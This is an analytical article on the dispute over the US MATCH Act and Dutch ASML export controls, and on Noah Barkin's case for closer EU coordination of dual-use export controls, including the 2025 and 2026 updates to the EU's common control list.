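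A public ultimatum written into American law would make it much harder for Dutch ministers to present a third extension of their export controls as their own decision. Earlier American pressure left them room to do that when they extended the controls in 2023 and again in 2024, after Washington had moved first. The bill's supporters can point to those extensions as precedent, and a deadline might look like the quickest way to another.

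The reaction so far looks largely as Barkin predicted. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) reports that Dutch ministers travelled to Washington in June for the second time in a short period to discuss the bill, and that Sjoerdsma seemed mainly irritated by the talks. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, said on 4 December that the cabinet would follow parliament in sending a letter to Congress. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, has also raised concerns, and the headline of The Star's *EU backs Netherlands in fight over US curbs on ASML’s China business* (2026) gives the European position as "agreed not imposed". The dispute has also been useful to Beijing. In the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML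 exposes ‘America First’* (2026) presents the Dutch protests as proof that Washington tramples on its allies' sovereignty, which is the kind of propaganda Barkin had warned American officials about.

Barkin's commentary in 2026, including his January and May newsletters, has been more about trade than chip controls. At the 2023 hearing, however, he said European leaders would be more inclined to hedge if they lacked a reliable partner in Washington, though their view of China would not necessarily change.

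The Dutch have not followed that forecast exactly. In June 2026 they joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI and tries to reduce reliance on Chinese technology. Darroch (2026), in *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act*, writes that the government hoped joining would persuade Congress that further limits on ASML were unnecessary. It did not stop the bill, and support in Washington grew in November after reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a businesswoman whom American officials suspect of spying for China. Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset.

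Congress is due to vote on the bill later in December, while Republicans still control both houses. The bill's supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill. Sjoerdsma is cutting short a visit to Qatar to spend two days lobbying in Washington. If the bill becomes law, the Dutch government plans to work with the EU to limit the damage, possibly through countermeasures, and to ask the United States not to enforce the law.

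## Does Barkin think the EU or its member states should decide on controls?

The Dutch government wants the EU's help against the MATCH Act, but it decides for itself which machines ASML may sell. Barkin has argued since 2020 that such national control leaves individual countries too exposed to outside pressure. He wants governments to coordinate much more closely and the European Commission to have a formal role, but he does not propose, in the 2020 paper or his later newsletters, that the EU should grant or refuse licences.

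### Who decides now

The EU's common list of dual-use goods, Annex I of its 2021 dual-use regulation, has more than 1,800 items, according to WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025). Exporters in all 27 countries need authorisation to send these goods outside the EU, and national authorities decide on their applications. The list has traditionally followed the decisions of the Wassenaar Arrangement and three similar forums for missiles, nuclear goods, and chemical and biological weapons. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), the EU had no legal power to adopt uniform controls independently of those forums, except in a few narrow areas such as cyber-surveillance.

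Under Article 9 of the regulation, a member state can, for reasons of public security or human rights, control goods that are not on the common list. The Dutch used this article for immersion DUV machines. Article 10 allows other governments to require licences for the same goods once the Commission has published the national list. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, calls these "transmissible controls", but no government has to adopt another's.

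Companies can get around a country's export controls by selling through another member state, because national controls do not apply to trade inside the EU. If Spain controls a component for quantum computers and Portugal does not, a Spanish company may be unable to ship the component to China, but it can sell it to a Portuguese customer, who can then export it legally. The European Commission calls this "forum shopping". It also complains that governments need not consult anyone before adopting a national list, and that many act on other countries' lists only through private notices to individual exporters. Companies therefore cannot look up which controls apply where.

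Russia widened the gap. Since invading Ukraine in 2022, it has reportedly used Wassenaar's consensus rule to block new controls on emerging technologies, though members still agreed on some changes in 2024 and 2025. Because the EU list followed Wassenaar, Russia could in practice also hold up additions to EU law.

### What Barkin proposed in 2020

The 2021 regulation did not exist when Barkin wrote his first paper. European negotiators had argued for nearly three and a half years about reforming the old one, mainly over cyber-surveillance, which was only one of 14 technology categories that Washington was considering for controls. Barkin feared that the EU would have no common answer when the Americans turned to AI and their other first targets. Barkin ended the paper with three cautious recommendations:

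- Member states "should consider" giving the Commission a formal mandate to explore the risks of emerging technologies, as they had done for investment screening and 5G.
- Leaders of the biggest countries should make the subject a political priority, and turn loose working groups and voluntary workshops into organised coordination that feeds into policy.
- Governments and the EU should explore new bodies that deal with technology, trade and security together, and bring in experts from outside government.

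Japan was adding an economic unit to its National Security Secretariat, and Barkin thought similar councils in Germany and at EU level deserved "a closer look". He also wanted the affected countries, including Germany, France, the Netherlands, Sweden and Finland, to formalise their exchange of information and involve the Commission.

A mandate to explore risks would let the Commission gather information and compare national assessments, but governments would still choose what to control. The precedents Barkin cites worked this way. In investment screening, for example, the Commission can give an opinion on a foreign takeover, but the national government decides.

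Barkin seems to have favoured giving the EU some power over the common list, but to have regarded this as politically out of reach. It would have been a real transfer of power, even with national authorities still deciding on each sale. He complained that the EU could not add controls itself and had no formal mandate to study emerging technologies, and he called it "essential" to address both weaknesses. He wrote that without greater autonomy for the Commission, the EU would "struggle to respond" jointly to American pressure. Yet he advised governments to settle for a limited reform that might leave this autonomy out, because he thought continued deadlock would be worse.

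Barkin's later newsletters go no further than the paper. In February 2023 he urged the big member states and the Commission to "coordinate more closely with each other" so that Europe could speak to the United States "at eye level". The blunter claim in the January 2024 issue, that "the only solution is more coordination", comes from a Commission official he quoted.

### The failed approach to Berlin

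In the months before the January 2023 deal, Barkin reported, the Dutch tried and failed to persuade Berlin and other capitals to work on "a more unified response" to the American controls. Germany had a direct interest, because Zeiss makes the optics for ASML's machines and Trumpf makes lasers for the EUV models. An EU official complained to Barkin that Germany and France talked of going "our own European way" but could not say what that way was.

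*The power of control*, a 2023 paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, explains why German cooperation mattered. Dutch controls on a complete machine did not automatically cover parts made in Germany, so Zeiss or Trumpf might still have been legally able to sell key components to a Chinese toolmaker. Zeiss was unlikely to do so because ASML owns almost a quarter of the Zeiss subsidiary that makes the optics. The gap would be more serious for a technology with several European suppliers that had no such ties.

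The episode is good evidence for coordination but weaker evidence for giving the EU more power, because Germany could have closed the gap with its own national list. Barkin also does not say whether the Dutch wanted Germany to match the American controls or help resist them, so it is unclear whether a joint response would have meant a tougher line on China or on Washington.

Barkin placed more weight on the deadlock in the Wassenaar Arrangement. In November 2023 he wrote that if the forum failed again, reluctant governments "may have no choice but to rethink their approach". Its members then failed, for the second year in a row, to agree on controls for emerging technologies.

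His third argument was that a divided Europe would be "increasingly vulnerable". The other member states share that risk even when one government decides alone. If China challenged the Dutch rules at the World Trade Organization, the Commission would have to defend them for the whole EU. Retaliation can also spread to other member states. According to ECFR, after Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office in 2021, China cut off trade with the country and threatened companies elsewhere in the EU that used Lithuanian products, including German carmakers.

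### From "fast-track" to "slow-roll"

In March 2023, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen gave a speech on de-risking, which means reducing dangerous dependencies on China and leaks of sensitive technology without cutting trade in general. In June she presented a strategy for economic security, the EU's name for policies that treat trade, investment and technology as security matters. The strategy called for faster and better coordinated export controls.

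By the time the Commission published detailed proposals in January 2024, Barkin thought a "fast-track" approach had become a "slow-roll" one. Von der Leyen had scaled back her plans to overhaul export controls and to screen European investment in countries such as China. A decision on screening those outbound investments would not come before the end of 2025. Barkin considered only a reform of the rules on foreign investment coming into the EU certain. EUbusiness' *EU strengthens screening of foreign investment* (2026) shows that he was right about the reform, though it took more than two years.

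Barkin blamed the retreat on four overlapping camps, which a veteran EU diplomat had described to him as an "unholy alliance". Germany led the free traders, who opposed further restrictions on companies. A smaller group around France refused to copy the American approach to China. Many more countries feared that the Commission was using economic security to gain power. Countries in the last camp did not produce the technologies in question and saw little reason to spend money and staff monitoring them.

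Barkin replied that all of them were "missing the bigger picture", because each country would face growing pressure from Washington and Beijing if Europe did not quickly define its own approach. His newsletter understates their case, giving each camp one sentence and quoting no member in its defence.

### The case for national control

The EU treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and voters hold their own government to account for it. Licensing decisions can also depend on intelligence about the buyer, which national agencies collect and may not want to share with 26 other governments.

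The legal part of this argument is weaker than it sounds. In two 1995 cases, the European Court of Justice ruled that limits on dual-use exports fall under the EU's common trade policy even when their purpose is security. National governments can add controls because the EU regulation allows them to, and the EU could change the regulation. But the rulings do not show that the EU would judge the risks better than national governments.

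National control can also be faster. ECFR prefers a different system but says that under this one, a country with an important technology can act without long negotiations, revise its rules as the technology changes, and let others follow. The Dutch published their final regulation five months after the January 2023 deal, while the EU had needed about five years to agree on the 2021 regulation.

Only a few countries make the technology, so in a joint decision, governments with no chip equipment industry would help decide ASML's future while carrying little of the cost. If the decision had to be unanimous, every government would have a veto, including any that Beijing had courted. In January 2024, Barkin called Hungary's Viktor Orbán China's best friend in the EU. Majority voting would remove the veto but let other countries overrule the Netherlands on its most valuable company.

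French worries about copying Washington were reasonable too. The United States had already written detailed chip rules and the EU had nothing comparable, so a Commission trying to produce a common policy quickly might well have started from the American text.

Barkin has a good answer to the French, since the Dutch ended up adopting much of the American policy while Europe had no alternative to offer. His answer to the countries worried about the Commission is poor, because they could agree that Europe needs a common approach and still want national governments to run it.

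### Would a united EU have resisted Washington?

ECFR's immediate proposal is close to Barkin's. Under a non-binding framework, member states would agree on which risks justify a control and share their analysis when they introduce one, but each would still make its own decision. For the longer term, ECFR suggests a new instrument that would let ministers vote by qualified majority to restrict exports of a particular technology to a particular country. Unlike Barkin's recommendations, this would move power to the EU. ECFR also proposes that willing Wassenaar members keep an additional list, which Russia could not block.

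Chorzempa and von Daniels, writing for the German institute SWP, want a more centralised review of how countries apply their controls, and a successor or supplement to Wassenaar. They also hope the EU will adopt controls strong enough for the United States to stop applying its foreign direct product rule to trade with Europe. The precedent is from 2022, when the United States exempted allies from the version of the rule aimed at Russia after they had imposed similar restrictions.

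Barkin hoped that a united Europe could push back when American measures went too far. Under the SWP proposal, Europe would instead win relief by adopting strict measures of its own. The chip controls have so far been closer to the SWP proposal, since the Netherlands earned its December 2024 exemption through strict national controls, without a common EU position.

A united EU would also have faced the same technical problem as the Dutch, because ASML's machines contain American parts and the EU could not have changed that before 2023. The EU could have threatened to retaliate in trade, but it relied on the United States for its security during the war in Ukraine, and ECFR thought this dependence had already weakened its bargaining position. Tariffs are a rough test of the EU's bargaining power, because the Commission negotiates them for all 27 countries. In July 2025 it accepted an American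 tariff of 15 per cent on most European exports.

European unity would probably have given the Dutch more say over the timing and scope of the controls, but they still couldn't have refused them. It might have helped more against Beijing, which would have had to consider the whole European market before retaliating. Either benefit would have required Germany and France to agree on a position first, which they had not done in 2023. Because Berlin was reluctant, a joint decision might just have come later.

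### The common list since 2024

The January 2024 white paper contained four main proposals: adding the items blocked at Wassenaar to the common list, creating a senior political forum on export controls, coordinating new national lists, and bringing forward a review of the 2021 regulation. Delays to the last two support Barkin's description of a slow-roll. The Commission had promised a recommendation on national lists before its term ended in 2024 but published it in April 2025. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes its recommendation on coordination of national export control lists* (2025) reports that every step in it is voluntary. The Commission had wanted to review the regulation in early 2025, but its *Open Public Consultation and Call for Evidence* did not open until July 2026.

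The common list changed much more. The update that took effect on 15 November 2025 included, for the first time, items that Wassenaar and the other forums had not agreed, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. These items are in a new "500" series, which includes quantum computers. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* lists lithography, etching and thin-film deposition equipment among the additions and changes in the update as a whole. Some of these categories were already on the Dutch list of 2023, and the Dutch government revised its national rules to fit the new EU list.

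The procedure for amending the common list suggests a more modest change than the transfer of power described in the title of Holland High Tech's *EU takes over export control of dual-use technologies to bypass Russian blockade* (2025). The Commission can amend the list itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within two months, but the changes must reflect international commitments that the member states have made. The European Commission (2025) explained that all of them had told it on 23 May that they accepted commitments to control the additional items. Governments therefore agreed first, and the Commission turned their agreement into a rule for the whole EU. National authorities still issue the licences.

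This went further than Barkin's 2020 recommendation of a mandate to study risks, and it partly fixed the weakness he had identified. He had also predicted that failure at Wassenaar would force a rethink, and about two years later it did. By then Germany and France, which had been reluctant, were among at least seven countries that had adopted national lists for emerging technologies.

The Commission used the same approach again in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that the update adds equipment for inspecting EUV masks, machines for cleaning single wafers, and some advanced computing chips. The update combines decisions by Wassenaar and two other forums with further commitments by EU countries. National lists remain alongside the common one, and in July 2026 the Commission published a new compilation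 of them, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

In October 2026 Barkin told Euronews that Europeans were "far more united" on a tougher trade stance towards China after a shift in Germany. Xu (2026) documents this shift in *France, Germany put up united front against China's economic 'challenges'*. In July 2026 Berlin joined Paris in asking Brussels for stronger defences, as the EU's trade deficit with China grew by more than a billion dollars a day. Froman (2026), in *Trading Places*, sees Europe preparing for a possible trade war while Washington emphasises détente with Beijing.

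That unity concerns imports more than export controls. A tariff on Chinese goods can protect German manufacturers in their home market, although those that sell in China may fear retaliation. An export control directly reduces German companies' sales. The EU can also already impose tariffs, so a German government can support them without giving up authority over what its own companies may sell.
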